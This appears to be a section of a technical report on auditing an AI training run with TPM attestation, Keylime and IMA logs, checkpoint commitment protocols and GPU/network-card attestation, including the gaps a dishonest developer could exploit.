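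Keylime's revocation notice can cut a server off from the network. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), servers encrypted their traffic to each other with keys that Keylime could revoke. Keylime detected a policy violation in under a second, and the other servers had dropped their connections to the compromised server within about three seconds of the start of the process.

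That is useful against an intruder, but an auditor of run R mainly wants a complete history. If the verifier stops polling server 17 in the first week because of one harmless script, the record will contain no quotes from the remaining weeks. The missing history can be recovered as long as the server keeps running, because IMA continues to log and extend PCR 10. A restart clears the log and PCR 10, so someone has to save the log and a quote beforehand.

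Keylime's default settings also do not fully establish the machine's identity. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, no Keylime component checks by default that the TPM belongs to the server the agent names, so the agent could report a false name. Administrators can add this check with a manufacturer's device certificate or their own inventory of keys. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) adds that Keylime has no mechanism to prove that the registrar is reliable. If someone compromises the registrar, every later record that depends on a false registration is worthless. An auditor who suspects the developer should therefore run the registrar as well as the verifier.

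### Where the list of approved files comes from

A runtime policy maps file paths to acceptable digests, and can also list signing keys to trust and paths to ignore. According to Keylime's documentation, a file on the ignore list can change without causing a failure. The auditor should probably read this list first, because a single pattern covering the training code's folder would let any training code pass.

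Keylime's tools can build a policy from several sources. The quickest is a running server, but this again relies on trust on first use, because the approved list then contains whatever the developer had installed. The tools can also calculate digests from the packages in a Linux distributor's repository, without touching any of the 64 servers. This gives the auditor reference values from a party with no stake in run R, but they don't cover the training code.

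Signatures can replace many of the digests. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.3 includes file signatures in its packages, and the Keylime verifier can accept any file with a valid signature. The policy is then shorter and still works after routine updates. But Keylime's developers warn that signatures, unlike digests, don't protect against someone renaming a file or replacing it with an older signed version.

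Updates cause problems for digest-based policies. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experimental study of Keylime, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (Ruffin and colleagues, 2025). The study found that unexpected operating-system updates can make attestation fail on a server that nobody has attacked. It also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers evade detection by IMA. According to *PRA-TLS*, dynamically generated policies mitigate these problems, but verification still depends on continuous online monitoring.

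Generated policies reduce false alarms because the verifier can have the new digests ready when the updated files first run. They probably help less against evasion, since a better list of digests can't add an unmeasured file to the log. False alarms aren't fully solved either. *Toward usable open source remote attestation for cloud and edge*, a June 2025 talk (Sturmann and Peters, 2025), still included policy generation and update handling among the needs that existing tools had to meet.

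The software freeze that simplifies the boot check would also avoid many of these false alarms, as long as the developer turns off automatic updates on all 64 servers.

### A training node, file by file

The table compares two example policies, Keylime's demonstration policy and the default in the Linux kernel's documentation, on the files that server 17 needs for run R. NCCL is NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs.

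| File | Event that IMA can measure | In the log under Keylime's policy? | In the log under the kernel's default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver and other kernel modules | The kernel loads a module | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware file that a driver loads | The kernel loads firmware | No | Yes |
| CUDA libraries and NCCL, on the server's disk | A program maps a library into memory | Yes | Yes |
| The same libraries in a container | The same | No | Yes |
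| Python interpreter, on the server's disk | The kernel executes a program | Yes | Yes |
| Training script passed to Python | A program reads a file | No | Only if the program runs as root |
| GPU code compiled during the run | None, unless a program loads it from a file | No | Rarely |

The first row covers a gap in measured boot, which often ends before Linux loads the GPU driver. With either policy, loading a modified driver adds a different digest to the log. The auditor may still struggle to find a reference value, because many installations compile part of the driver on the server, and the result then depends on the compiler and kernel version as well as on NVIDIA's code. The simplest solution is to compile the driver once, in a way the auditor can repeat, and install the same file on all 64 servers.

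Containers make the biggest difference to what the log covers. A container image is a stack of file layers, which container software commonly presents to programs through a file system called overlayfs. Keylime's demonstration policy skips overlayfs, with the comment "when containers are used we almost always want to ignore them". This makes sense for a company whose servers run hundreds of changing images, but a training job often runs in a container that includes Python, the CUDA libraries, NCCL and the training code. Under this policy, Server 17 could produce a flawless log of its host operating system, with thousands of entries, that includes none of the software that trained X.

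The developer can delete that exemption. This should be manageable for run R because the 64 servers presumably all use the same image, so one list of digests covers them. The log becomes a privacy problem if several customers share a server, because each customer's auditor could read about everyone's files. *Privacy-Preserving Container Attestation* (Ferro, Bravi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving each container its own measurements. A tenant can then check one container and its dependencies without learning about the others, and the paper reports low latency however many containers the server runs. An auditor who suspects the operator would still want the whole server's log, since a program outside the container can interfere with the job inside it.

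Both example policies also skip tmpfs, an in-memory file system, so code that runs from there leaves no entry. Linux can start a new kernel without going back through the firmware, so the firmware can't measure it. Keylime's policy doesn't measure the new kernel either, and Linux's default policy records it only as one of the many files that root opens for reading. IMA has a separate rule type for this case, and an auditor should ask for that rule.

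### Why a Python script can go unmeasured

An IMA policy that measures only executed programs, shared libraries and kernel modules can miss a Python script, depending on how the user starts it. If the user executes `train.py` directly, the kernel treats the script as a program, and IMA measures both the script and the Python interpreter. If the user types `python train.py`, the kernel executes only the interpreter, which then reads `train.py` as an ordinary file, so IMA measures the interpreter but not the script.

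Training jobs commonly start in the second way. Executing the script directly would fix only part of the problem, because most of a training job's code is in other Python files that the script imports, and the interpreter reads those files too.

Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois, raised this on the Linux integrity mailing list after experiments with Keylime. Measuring every file read would capture the scripts, but Wang suspected the volume of measurements would be unmanageable and the performance "unbearable". The kernel can't easily distinguish code from data, so Wang concluded that interpreters should notify the kernel of each file they are about to run.

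Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, pointed Wang to a way to do this, a set of patches by Mickaël Salaün that had just gone into Linux 6.14. The patches let an interpreter check whether the kernel allows it to execute a script. A related change makes IMA measure the script during this check, even if the user passed it as an argument.

To fix this, Server 17 would need Linux 6.14 or later and a version of Python that makes the request for imported files as well as for `train.py`. An auditor can test this by running a harmless new script that imports a harmless new module, then checking whether both appear in the log.

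On an older system, a narrower rule can do much of the same work. IMA rules can apply to a single file system, which the rule identifies by a unique number. The developer could put all Python code on a file system of its own and measure every read from it:

`measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=MAY_READ fsuuid=<identifier>`

This records the training script and its imports without hashing dataset D. It also works when the job runs under an ordinary user account, whose reads the kernel's default policy ignores. It would still miss Python code from anywhere else, so the auditor would have to confirm that the job's settings don't point to another folder.

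### Why a file may appear only once

IMA normally measures and logs a file on first use and again only if the file changes, which keeps the log short. The log therefore lists the distinct files that the policy covered since the last restart, but not how often or when each ran.

Wang described two cases where this matters. In the first, a program runs from a folder on Keylime's ignore list, so the verifier ignores its entry. If someone then moves the program to another folder on the same file system, IMA treats it as the same file and adds no entry for the new location, which the verifier would have flagged. In the second, an administrator updates a vulnerable program, and the log contains an entry for each version. If an attacker later restores the old version at the same path, it runs without a third entry.

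Zohar first replied that an update normally creates a new file, which IMA measures on first access. Wang answered that this didn't cover either case. A move keeps the same file, and in Wang's tests the restored old version stayed out of the log whether or not it was a new file, as long as the path was the same. Zohar also wrote that developers had discussed making measurements expire after a set time, but nobody had submitted patches. Zohar invited Wang to submit them.

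The second case is a bigger problem for a training record. Suppose the developer reports that the job switched from data loader L1 to L2 at step 10,000 because L1 failed to remove some copyrighted text. The log for server 17 has an entry for L1 followed by one for L2. The log would look the same if the job had gone back to L1 an hour later and used it until the end.

Restarting all 64 servers just before the run removes most of this ambiguity about earlier software, because the new log contains only what ran after the restart. If the developer replaces a file partway through, another restart creates a separate log for the new version. Training jobs usually save checkpoints they can resume from, so a restart loses some computing time but not the whole run.

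### Code that a job compiles for the GPU

Programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, but they are unrelated to the Linux kernel. Some come precompiled in libraries such as CUDA's, and IMA's digest of the library covers them. But many training frameworks also compile GPU kernels during the run to suit the specific model and GPU. A compiler on the server generates the machine code, and the GPU driver copies it to the GPU.

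IMA's rules apply to files, and a newly compiled GPU kernel may exist only in memory. The server's CPU never executes it, so IMA's rules for programs don't apply. If the framework saves compiled kernels in a cache folder and reloads them, a rule for file reads could record them, but caches are often in temporary folders, which policies tend to exclude. Even if IMA recorded the file, the auditor would have a digest of a file that didn't exist before the run and that no supplier can vouch for.

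Conversely, Keylime can mark an honest server as failed. Some of these compilers also produce small libraries for the CPU, which the framework loads like any other library. IMA records these files, and Keylime's check fails because they aren't on the approved list.

There are roughly three ways to deal with GPU kernels that are compiled during the run. First, the developer could compile them all beforehand, include them in the container image and turn off compilation during the run. This gives the strongest evidence, but it may slow the run if the framework can't determine in advance which kernels it will need. Second, the developer could record the compiler, its settings and the code it compiles. The auditor could then repeat the compilation and compare the results, if the compiler produces the same output each time. Third, the job itself could hash each compiled kernel before loading it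 and record the digest in the TPM, but the auditor would have to trust the part of the framework that does the hashing.

All three stop where the driver takes over. Even a complete list of compiled kernels wouldn't show that the GPU executed them.

### What measurement costs

IMA must read and hash a whole file before a program can use it, so its overhead depends mainly on how much data the policy covers. Programs and libraries add little overhead because the server hashes each of them once and then uses it for weeks. The 2019 bare-metal cloud study tested IMA on a compilation of the Linux kernel, chosen because it reads many files and runs many programs. This workload is demanding for IMA, but it doesn't represent a training job well, because training starts a few programs and then reads enormous data files.

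Hashing those data files could add noticeable overhead. Suppose dataset D takes up 10 terabytes and one CPU core can hash a gigabyte per second. A server that reads all of D would need 10,000 seconds of one core's time for hashing, or almost three hours, which is small compared with a run of several weeks. The individual delays matter more than the total, because a data loader that needs a few examples from a large file has to wait until the kernel has hashed the whole file, and the GPUs may have to wait as well.

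The Linux kernel offers a partial remedy called fs-verity. It calculates a file's digest in advance from a tree of block hashes, then checks each block as a program reads it. IMA rules can specify this digest instead of the ordinary file hash. The file has to be read-only and on a file system that supports fs-verity, which may rule out a cluster's shared network storage.

Producing quotes takes little time by comparison. Sasaki and colleagues timed a secure connection that included a hash of the application, a TPM quote and further evidence from the CPU. The median was 1.3 seconds, against about 3 milliseconds for an ordinary connection. If a Keylime check on server 17 took as long, one check a minute would take up about 2% of the time, and the GPUs could keep working during each check. These figures come from an ordinary Intel server, so a developer would still want to test the full policy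 on a few training servers before using it on all 64.

### What the log adds to the host-code claim

IMA is better at showing that unapproved code did not run than at showing that approved code did. A TPM doesn't check which program sends it a digest. According to Keylime's *Attestation Security*, any program on the server can therefore append a log entry that the verifier can't distinguish from a real one. But no program can remove an entry without causing the replay to fail.

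If the log for server 17 has no unapproved entries and the policy covers containers and Python files, the auditor has fairly good evidence that no unapproved program ran from the server's disks. An entry for the approved `train.py` is weaker evidence that the script ran, because an insider with root access could have added the entry without running it.

The design by Sasaki and colleagues reduces this problem. A background program hashes the application's code when the application asks for evidence, so the result doesn't depend on an old log entry. SELinux, a Linux feature that can restrict even root's programs, lets only that background program use the TPM functions involved. The design assumes nobody can alter the kernel or the SELinux policy after start-up.

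Keylime's threat model similarly assumes that the attacker may control the network and the server's files and memory, but not the kernel's measurement code, the registrar, the tenant or the verifier. This fits an outside intruder well. If an intruder installs a new program on server 17, this adds a log entry that can't be erased later, and the next check exposes it. An insider is harder to rule out, because the person who installs the program may also be able to edit the runtime policy or interfere with the running kernel.

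The operator normally controls everything on Keylime's list. For run R, the developer would have to let the auditor operate the registrar and the verifier and decide what goes into the runtime policy. That would prevent the developer from approving its own changes, but the developer would still physically control the servers and could train on other servers.

Even an accurate and complete log identifies only files, not what the job did with them. IMA doesn't record a program's arguments or environment variables. The developer could launch the approved `train.py` with a different learning rate, or skip half of the steps, and the log for server 17 could be identical.

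## How can a training job record its settings and checkpoints in a TPM?

The training program can hash details that IMA doesn't log, such as the learning rate of run R and the step at which the job saved each checkpoint, and extend the digests into the TPM. This gives the auditor a signed, ordered list of what the job reported. The list is the main TPM evidence for the claims about declared inputs and checkpoint origin, but its reliability depends on the program that does the hashing.

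### A recording protocol for run R

A workable protocol has seven steps. The auditor operates the verifier, and both sides agree beforehand which TPM register will hold the digests.

1. The verifier issues a random job number for run R.
2. The developer writes a *start statement*. It contains the job number, the attestation keys of all 64 servers, and the digests of configuration C, the container image, the starting weights and the manifest of dataset D.
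3. Each server hashes the start statement and extends the digest into the agreed register.
4. The verifier sends a fresh number and obtains an opening quote from each server. The quote covers the boot registers, IMA's PCR 10 and the agreed register.
5. Training begins. Whenever the job saves a checkpoint, each server hashes its part. The job combines the results into one digest, and every server extends the digest of a *checkpoint statement* with the job number, the step number and the combined digest.
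6. The verifier requests a new quote from each server after every checkpoint.
7. When training ends, every server extends a closing statement that identifies the final checkpoint, and the verifier obtains a final quote.

The developer can use an existing format for the manifest, which is a list of files with their digests. A talk at SciPy (2025) described how the OpenSSF Model Signing project, which signs bundles of machine-learning files, can also cover datasets and record everything in a single manifest.

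The job also has to keep a log of its statements, which the auditor replays in the same way as the boot log.

The job should hash each part of a checkpoint while writing it, because reading the file back later to hash it would give an insider time to swap it. If the digest will be public, the developer should also add a random value to C before hashing it. Configuration files are short and follow known formats, so a competitor could otherwise hash millions of plausible ones until one matched.

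A restart clears the register. The job can then extend it with a new start statement that contains the digest of the last quote and identifies the checkpoint from which training resumes. If server 17 crashes, the register loses whatever the job added since the last quote, so the verifier shouldn't wait until the end of the run to request one.

### Where to store the digests

A training job can record its settings and checkpoints in four places in the TPM, counting the two kinds of PCR that an application might reset as one. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires at least 24 PCRs. According to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, PCR 16 is for debugging, PCRs 17 to 22 are for a launch that measures a new system without a full restart, and PCR 23 is for applications.

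| Option | Can software erase earlier entries? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 16 or 23 | Yes, with a reset command | An insider can rebuild the list. |
| One of PCRs 8 to 15 | Only by restarting the machine | Linux components already use them. |
| Extendable TPM storage | Yes, by deleting and recreating it, unless the system prevents this | It needs preparation during start-up. |
| A signing key that works only in a given PCR state | There is no list to erase | A missing signature leaves no gap. |

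Ordinary software can reset **PCR 23**, the register a job would most obviously use. The Trusted Computing Group's draft protects PCRs 17 to 22 through *locality*, a hardware signal that identifies which part of the machine sent a command, but it explicitly excludes PCRs 16 and 23. Suppose the job on server 17 extended checkpoints K1, K2 and K3 into PCR 23, and an insider wants to remove K2. The insider resets the register, extends K1 and K3, and deletes K2 from the log. The next quote will match the edited log. The auditor would notice only if they had a quote taken after K2 was extended and before the reset, because the edited log can't reproduce it.

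**PCRs 8 to 15** don't have this weakness, but few of them are free on Linux. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which component uses each one and warns that taking over a register is likely to cause problems, especially if the components keep separate logs. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, AICert, a tool for recording fine-tuning runs, puts the digests of a job's inputs in PCR 14 and those of its outputs in PCR 8, which the registry assigns to the Shim loader and GRUB respectively. Mithril Security supplies the whole boot image, so it can account for the entries from Shim and GRUB. On server 17, the auditor would need GRUB's log as well as the job's to reproduce PCR 8.

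PCR 13 may be a better choice on servers that boot through GRUB alone, where it is probably unused. By default, systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, measures extension images into PCR 13 only on machines that boot through its own loader stub.

The draft profile requires no authorization to extend the boot registers, because start-up has to be fast. An insider could spoil the record for server 17 by adding random digests.

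**Extendable TPM storage** can make up for the shortage of free PCRs. A TPM has a small general-purpose memory, divided into slots called NV indexes. Arch Linux's *tpm2_nvextend(1)* documents a command that extends a slot like a PCR, if the slot was created with the type "extend". Poettering (2024), a systemd developer, proposed using these slots as "fake" PCRs because all the available real ones already had assigned uses. A training job can write to one using a standard tool's `--nvpcr=` option, which Arch Linux's *systemd-pcrphase.service* describes.

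But anyone with access to the TPM can delete such a slot and create it again, which resets it to zero. systemd makes this detectable in two ways. During start-up, it extends a hash of the slot's attributes into PCR 9, so a new slot with different attributes won't match. It also allows the slot's first write only from the initrd, so if an insider deletes the slot during run R and recreates it with the same attributes, the new slot can't accept its first entry.

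The Trusted Computing Group's library specification also allows a more drastic solution, creating a slot with a deletion rule that nobody can satisfy. That slot then takes up TPM memory permanently. Whichever method the developer chooses, an ordinary quote covers only PCRs, so the verifier also needs a signed statement of the slot's contents, which a separate command, TPM2_NV_Certify, produces.

**A signing key with a PCR policy** is a key that the TPM lets software use only while chosen PCRs hold approved values. The job signs each checkpoint statement with it. If the policy covers the boot registers, a valid signature shows that server 17 had started an approved kernel. The UAPI Group advises that registers for such policies should contain only data known in advance, so the policy should leave out PCR 10, which changes whenever IMA measures a new file, and any register that holds checkpoint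 digests.

The signatures are independent of each other, so they are a poor record of order. If the job signs 50 checkpoint statements and the developer throws away three, the other 47 are still valid. Serial numbers would reveal the gap, but an insider on the approved system could use the key to sign three replacements with the missing numbers.

For run R, the simplest choice is probably a PCR that software can't reset, with the TPM producing a quote after every checkpoint. PCR 23, which software can reset, is acceptable if the auditor's verifier collects those quotes reliably, since an insider can't alter copies that the auditor already holds.

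### What the clock and reset counters add

Each quote includes a small clock record. wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO* lists its four fields:

- `clock` counts milliseconds while the TPM has power.
- `resetCount` goes up each time the machine fully restarts.
- `restartCount` counts how often the machine has since resumed from sleep or hibernation.
- `safe` is "no" if the clock might be repeating values it reported before a sudden loss of power.

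Suppose server 17's quotes at steps 10,000 and 20,000 both have a `resetCount` of 12. The server didn't restart in between, so both quotes cover one unbroken list of digests. If the second quote instead has a count of 14 and the developer's record lists only one restart, the record omits one. The missing restart could have been routine maintenance, or someone could have started a different operating system, so the auditor can ask the developer what happened.

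The clock is less useful for measuring how long training took, because someone with the TPM owner's password can set it forward, though not back. It also doesn't give the date, but the verifier can get that from its own record of when it issued each fresh number and received the reply.

An operator can return the counters to zero by clearing the TPM. This normally also invalidates the attestation key, so the server would have to register again under a new key that isn't in the start statement.

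### A 70-billion-parameter checkpoint on 128 servers

Large models complicate the protocol because no single server holds the whole checkpoint. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 128 servers, twice as many as in run R. A common training setup stores 14 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages.

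70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB

980 GB ÷ 128 servers ≈ 7.7 GB per server

Each server writes and hashes its own 7.7 GB part, or *shard*, of the checkpoint. Hashing a shard takes about 7.7 seconds at the rate assumed earlier for dataset D, one gigabyte per second on one CPU core, and about 15 seconds on a core half as fast. Splitting the work makes sense because a single core would need more than 16 minutes to hash the whole checkpoint at the faster rate. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, 7.7 seconds is about 0.2% of the time, and the GPUs can continue training if the job first copies the data to the server's main memory.

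The job now has 128 digests, which it combines in a Merkle tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest is left.

| Stage | Number of digests | First digest at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shards | 128 | h1 = H(shard 1) |
| Round 1 | 64 | H(h1 ‖ h2) |
| Round 2 | 32 | H(H(h1 ‖ h2) ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4)) |
| Round 7 | 1 | The Merkle root |

The root is 32 bytes long and depends on every byte of the checkpoint. The tree also lets an auditor check one shard without downloading the whole 980 GB checkpoint. To confirm that shard 17 belongs to the checkpoint, the auditor needs the 7.7 GB shard and seven other digests, one for each round, which total 224 bytes.

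The verifier receives 128 quotes, each signed by a different TPM. A quote contains nothing that identifies the training job, so the start statement has to connect the quotes. Every server extends its register with the same start statement, which contains the job number and the list of 128 attestation keys. At each checkpoint, every server extends the register with the same checkpoint statement, which includes the Merkle root. If the register was empty on all 128 servers at the start, all 128 should report the same value after every checkpoint. The auditor can replay one log, compare the result with all 128 quotes, and look more closely at any server that differs.

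Servers often fail during long runs. If server 90 fails and a spare replaces it, the job can extend a statement of the change into the register on every server, and the verifier can obtain an opening quote from the spare. The spare's register will have a different history from then on and needs its own log.

The volume of evidence is manageable. Hourly checkpoints over 60 days produce 1,440 × 128 = 184,320 quotes. If each is one kilobyte, they total about 184 MB, excluding the boot and IMA logs.

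The developer also needs to record how the last checkpoint is converted into the file that customers receive. That file usually contains only the working weights, which here come to 140 GB, and is often in a different format, so its digest won't match anything in the record. The auditor should repeat the conversion from the last checkpoint and compare the result's digest with the released file's.

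### Commitment is not production

A valid series of quotes shows that software on the machine with this TPM supplied these digests in this order, each before the TPM signed the quote that covers it. It doesn't show that the training job used or produced the files with those digests.

Suppose the developer trains X in another building, on dataset D plus the test questions of a public benchmark. The developer then copies each checkpoint to the 64 declared servers on a believable schedule, and a small program on those servers hashes the files and extends the digests into their TPMs. Every signature, counter and Merkle root will be correct. A single computer could even calculate all the shard digests and send them to the other servers.

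The IMA log would make this harder, because it would record the small program, which is not on the auditor's approved list. A stronger link between the digest and the training requires that the auditor has examined the program that trains the model and hashes its weights, and that no other program can write to the register. The auditor can then infer that the program hashed the weights it had in memory. But those weights come back from the GPUs, and neither the TPM nor IMA records what the GPUs did.

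Commitment is still useful because it prevents the developer from changing its account later. If a regulator asks in June about a run that ended in January, the developer can't invent a new series of checkpoints that matches January's quotes. If a newspaper claims that its articles were in D, the developer has to produce the manifest it committed to before training. Anyone who re-runs a segment of the training can also use the recorded checkpoints as fixed points.

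Because the operator chooses which records to show, it could open ten records under different descriptions and publish only the most convenient one. If the auditor's verifier issues the job numbers, the auditor will know about the other nine and can ask what happened to them.

An insider could more simply make the job hash a poisoned checkpoint instead of the real one when it saves. The record would then match the poisoned file. An outside intruder who replaces a checkpoint in storage later is much easier to catch.

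### How AIBoMGen, Atlas and AICert produce their records

Three research and prototype systems address the gap between commitment and production by taking control of the training software away from the developer. They differ in whom the auditor must trust instead.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains the model for the developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings. A worker program runs a fixed training procedure in a container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and writes the hashes into a signed record using in-toto, a framework for documenting each step in a software supply chain. The platform then signs a bill of materials that refers to this record.

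AIBoMGen uses neither a TPM nor a confidential virtual machine. The auditor has to trust the platform and its operator, because one platform key signs everything. Developers can't run their own code on the platform, which prevents them from tampering with the hashing but also rules out custom training scripts. The prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow.

Vandendriessche and colleagues tested AIBoMGen on one machine with an RTX 3060, a consumer GPU. Generating the record took about 0.39 seconds for a 13-second training job and about 0.38 seconds for a 231-second one. The time evidently doesn't depend on the length of training, though these results are weak evidence of how long hashing a 980 GB checkpoint would take. The platform detected later changes to the files, but it would accept a poisoned dataset in a valid format. For run R, AIBoMGen would help only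 if someone other than the developer operated it. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

In Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues, a program that runs alongside the training job hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage. It signs the resulting record with a key generated inside Intel TDX, a CPU feature that protects a virtual machine from the server's administrators. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning to the original dataset. A modified version of Rekor, an append-only log, stores the records.

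Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two fairly small models, the language model BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results. Atlas lengthened training by less than 8%, but they describe the performance tests as preliminary. Besides the hardware, Atlas depends on trusting the log's operator, the verifiers and the model's users. Many A100 servers have CPUs without TDX, and even on newer servers the GPU's work is outside the protected area. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that attestation is difficult for GPUs and other accelerators.

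AICert is the closest to the protocol for run R because it uses a TPM. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, it creates a virtual machine at a cloud provider from a fixed, public image. It then takes these steps:

1. Extend the digest of its server's certificate into PCR 15.
2. Extend the digests of the inputs into PCR 14.
3. Run the fine-tuning with Axolotl, an open-source training tool.
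4. Extend the digests of the outputs into PCR 8.
5. Request a quote of all the registers.

The measured image contains both the training software and the software that hashes the result, so an auditor who has read the code has some reason to link the hashed result to the training. But the TPM is virtual, so users have to trust the cloud provider, and Mithril Security asks them to trust its own image, server and verification tool too. It adds that AICert can certify only that a piece of code ran on some data, and that somebody else has to check what the code and data contain.

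Two details weaken the record. The training software supplies the figure for computing power used, so the TPM's signature shows only that the software reported that figure. Mithril Security also tells users to compare some input files by their SHA-1 digests, which a dishonest developer could exploit in the same way as SHA-1 entries in an IMA log.

| System | What signs the record | What it was tried on | Whom the auditor has to trust |
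|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform's key | Small TensorFlow jobs on one consumer GPU | The platform's operator |
| Atlas | A key inside Intel TDX | Fine-tuning of BERT and a BGE reranker | Intel, the log's operator and the verifiers |
| AICert | A virtual TPM | Fine-tuning with Axolotl | The cloud provider and Mithril Security |

No AI developer appears to have published a TPM-backed record of a full training run. Millet's *AICert v1.0* and the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* both describe AICert, a joint project of the institute and Mithril Security, as a proof of concept. Millet says it focuses on fine-tuning, with full training as a later aim.

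### Keeping the evidence for a later audit

The auditor of run R may arrive months after the training ended. Keylime normally overwrites its evidence once the verifier has evaluated it, so the auditor would have nothing left to check. Red Hat describes an extension called *durable attestation* that keeps the evidence so someone can repeat the verification later.

It stores the quotes with the boot and IMA logs, every version of the policy listing acceptable files and machines, and the registrar's record of which attestation key belongs to which TPM. Signatures on the policies and key records go into Rekor, so the developer can't add an unapproved script to an old policy without detection.

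To check server 17's state at step 10,000, the auditor would do the following:

1. Find the registration record for server 17's attestation key and confirm that it is in Rekor.
2. Check the signature on the stored quote, then use the quote to check the logs.
3. Look for repeated fresh numbers or TPM clock values that are out of order, either of which suggests that someone copied an old quote into the series.
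4. Retrieve the policy in force at the time, confirm its signature in Rekor, and compare the logs with it.

The TPM's signature exposes any alteration to a quote, so Red Hat argues that the party who collects the quotes no longer needs to be trusted. But a collector can also delete a quote or never request it. If quotes should arrive every minute and two consecutive ones are six hours apart, the auditor can see the gap in the clock record, and `resetCount` shows whether server 17 restarted during it. If the server didn't restart, the next IMA log still covers the missing hours.

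Repeated fresh numbers are also only a partial check when the developer runs the verifier, because the developer can generate as many as it likes. The developer could address this by sending the digest of each checkpoint statement to a public log as soon as the job creates the statement. The log's operator would then provide a date that the developer doesn't control. Publishing the full evidence would be unwise because attestation records reveal a lot about a company's systems, and Red Hat advises care in sharing them.

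When Red Hat described durable attestation in April 2023, the feature was still being implemented and was planned first as an experimental option. One of its uses is to apply a new policy to old evidence. If someone discovers next year that a library in run R's container image had a backdoor, the auditor could search the stored logs to find which of the 64 servers loaded it and between which checkpoints it first appeared.

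## What can GPUs and network cards attest with confidential computing off?

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and recent network cards can sign a report of their own identity and firmware with confidential computing off, but the A100s in run R have no documented way to do this. These reports help support the claim about accelerator identity, which the TPM and IMA can't support because both describe only the host. They don't help with the claim about computation, since nothing in them depends on the work a device has done.

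### An SPDM exchange, step by step

Most of these devices use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard from the industry group DMTF. One side, the *requester*, sends commands, and the device, the *responder*, replies. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* lists the commands that its network devices support. A typical exchange uses them in this order:

1. The requester and the device agree on a protocol version, optional features and algorithms (GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS). NVIDIA's network devices use SHA-384 for hashes and the P-384 elliptic curve for signatures.
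2. The requester asks for digests of the device's certificate chains, then fetches the chain it needs (GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE). It checks that the chain leads back to a manufacturer's root certificate.
3. The requester sends a random number (CHALLENGE). The device signs it together with the earlier messages. This shows that the device holds the private key for the certificate and that nobody in between altered the negotiation.
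4. The requester sends another random number and asks for measurements (GET_MEASUREMENTS). The device returns a numbered list of values with a signature that covers both the list and the random number.

A requester that wants only the measurements can skip the third step, because the signature in the fourth also proves possession of the key.

The signed measurements resemble a TPM quote, but the TPM in server 17 signs whatever digests the host sends it. An SPDM device measures itself, or a small security chip beside it does, so a modified Linux kernel can't supply false values. However, the auditor has to trust the device maker's firmware, which is usually not public.

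### A signing key that depends on the firmware

If an intruder could replace a network card's firmware and keep its signing key, the new firmware could sign the old measurements. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, prevents this by deriving the key from the firmware.

The device has a secret, S0, that only its first, unchangeable code can read. That code hashes the next stage of firmware and combines the hash with S0 in a one-way function F. It then blocks access to S0 and starts the next stage, which does the same for the stage after it:

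S1 = F(S0, H(first firmware stage))

S2 = F(S1, H(runtime firmware))

Each secret yields a key pair, and each stage issues a certificate for the next stage's key that includes the hash of the firmware that will use it. If the intruder replaces the runtime firmware, S2 changes and so does the signing key. The modified firmware can't calculate the old key because S1 is no longer accessible when it starts. A flaw in the first firmware stage is more serious, since an intruder who reads S1 there can calculate the approved runtime firmware's key. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for processors, also uses DICE.

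NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates for the BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. The first three are part of the device's firmware image. NVIDIA adds the fourth during production and stores it in write-protected memory. The device generates the last two each time it starts. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the runtime firmware. The sixth certificate's key signs the SPDM measurements. The page does not give the formula for deriving the keys, so an outsider can check the hashes in the certificates but not how the device produced its keys.

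Verifiers also need to handle a small incompatibility between network cards. BlueField-3 follows a draft of the standard and puts its firmware hashes in a certificate field that the Trusted Computing Group has reserved for another data structure. The newer ConnectX-9 uses a different field, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, so a program that reads one card's certificates may not find the hashes in the other's.

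### Through the host or through the management controller

A verifier can reach a device through the host over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and its expansion cards. It can also reach the device through the server's management controller, usually over a protocol called MCTP.

For the host route, NVIDIA offers a GPU library called Corelib. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib, it collects evidence from a GPU over SPDM without confidential computing mode. A request returns the GPU's architecture, the fresh number, the signed report and the certificate chain, according to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*. The program needs root access, so on server 17 the developer's administrators would control it.

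The management route doesn't depend on the host's operating system. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* gives the procedure for a GB200 switch tray, the unit that connects GPUs to each other within a rack:

1. The verifier logs in to the tray's management controller and asks for the list of components. The tray in NVIDIA's example lists five.
2. It picks one and sends a request with a fresh number.
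3. The controller runs the SPDM exchange with that component in the background.
4. The verifier fetches the signed result and the component's certificate chain.

NVIDIA also provides a command-line tool for the same tray. If the administrator doesn't supply a fresh number, the controller generates one. As with stored TPM quotes, the number should come from the auditor.

On either route, the device's signature prevents the software in between from changing the report, but that software can still withhold the report or forward the request to a different device. An attacker who starts in a management controller or a DPU can also interfere with the host.

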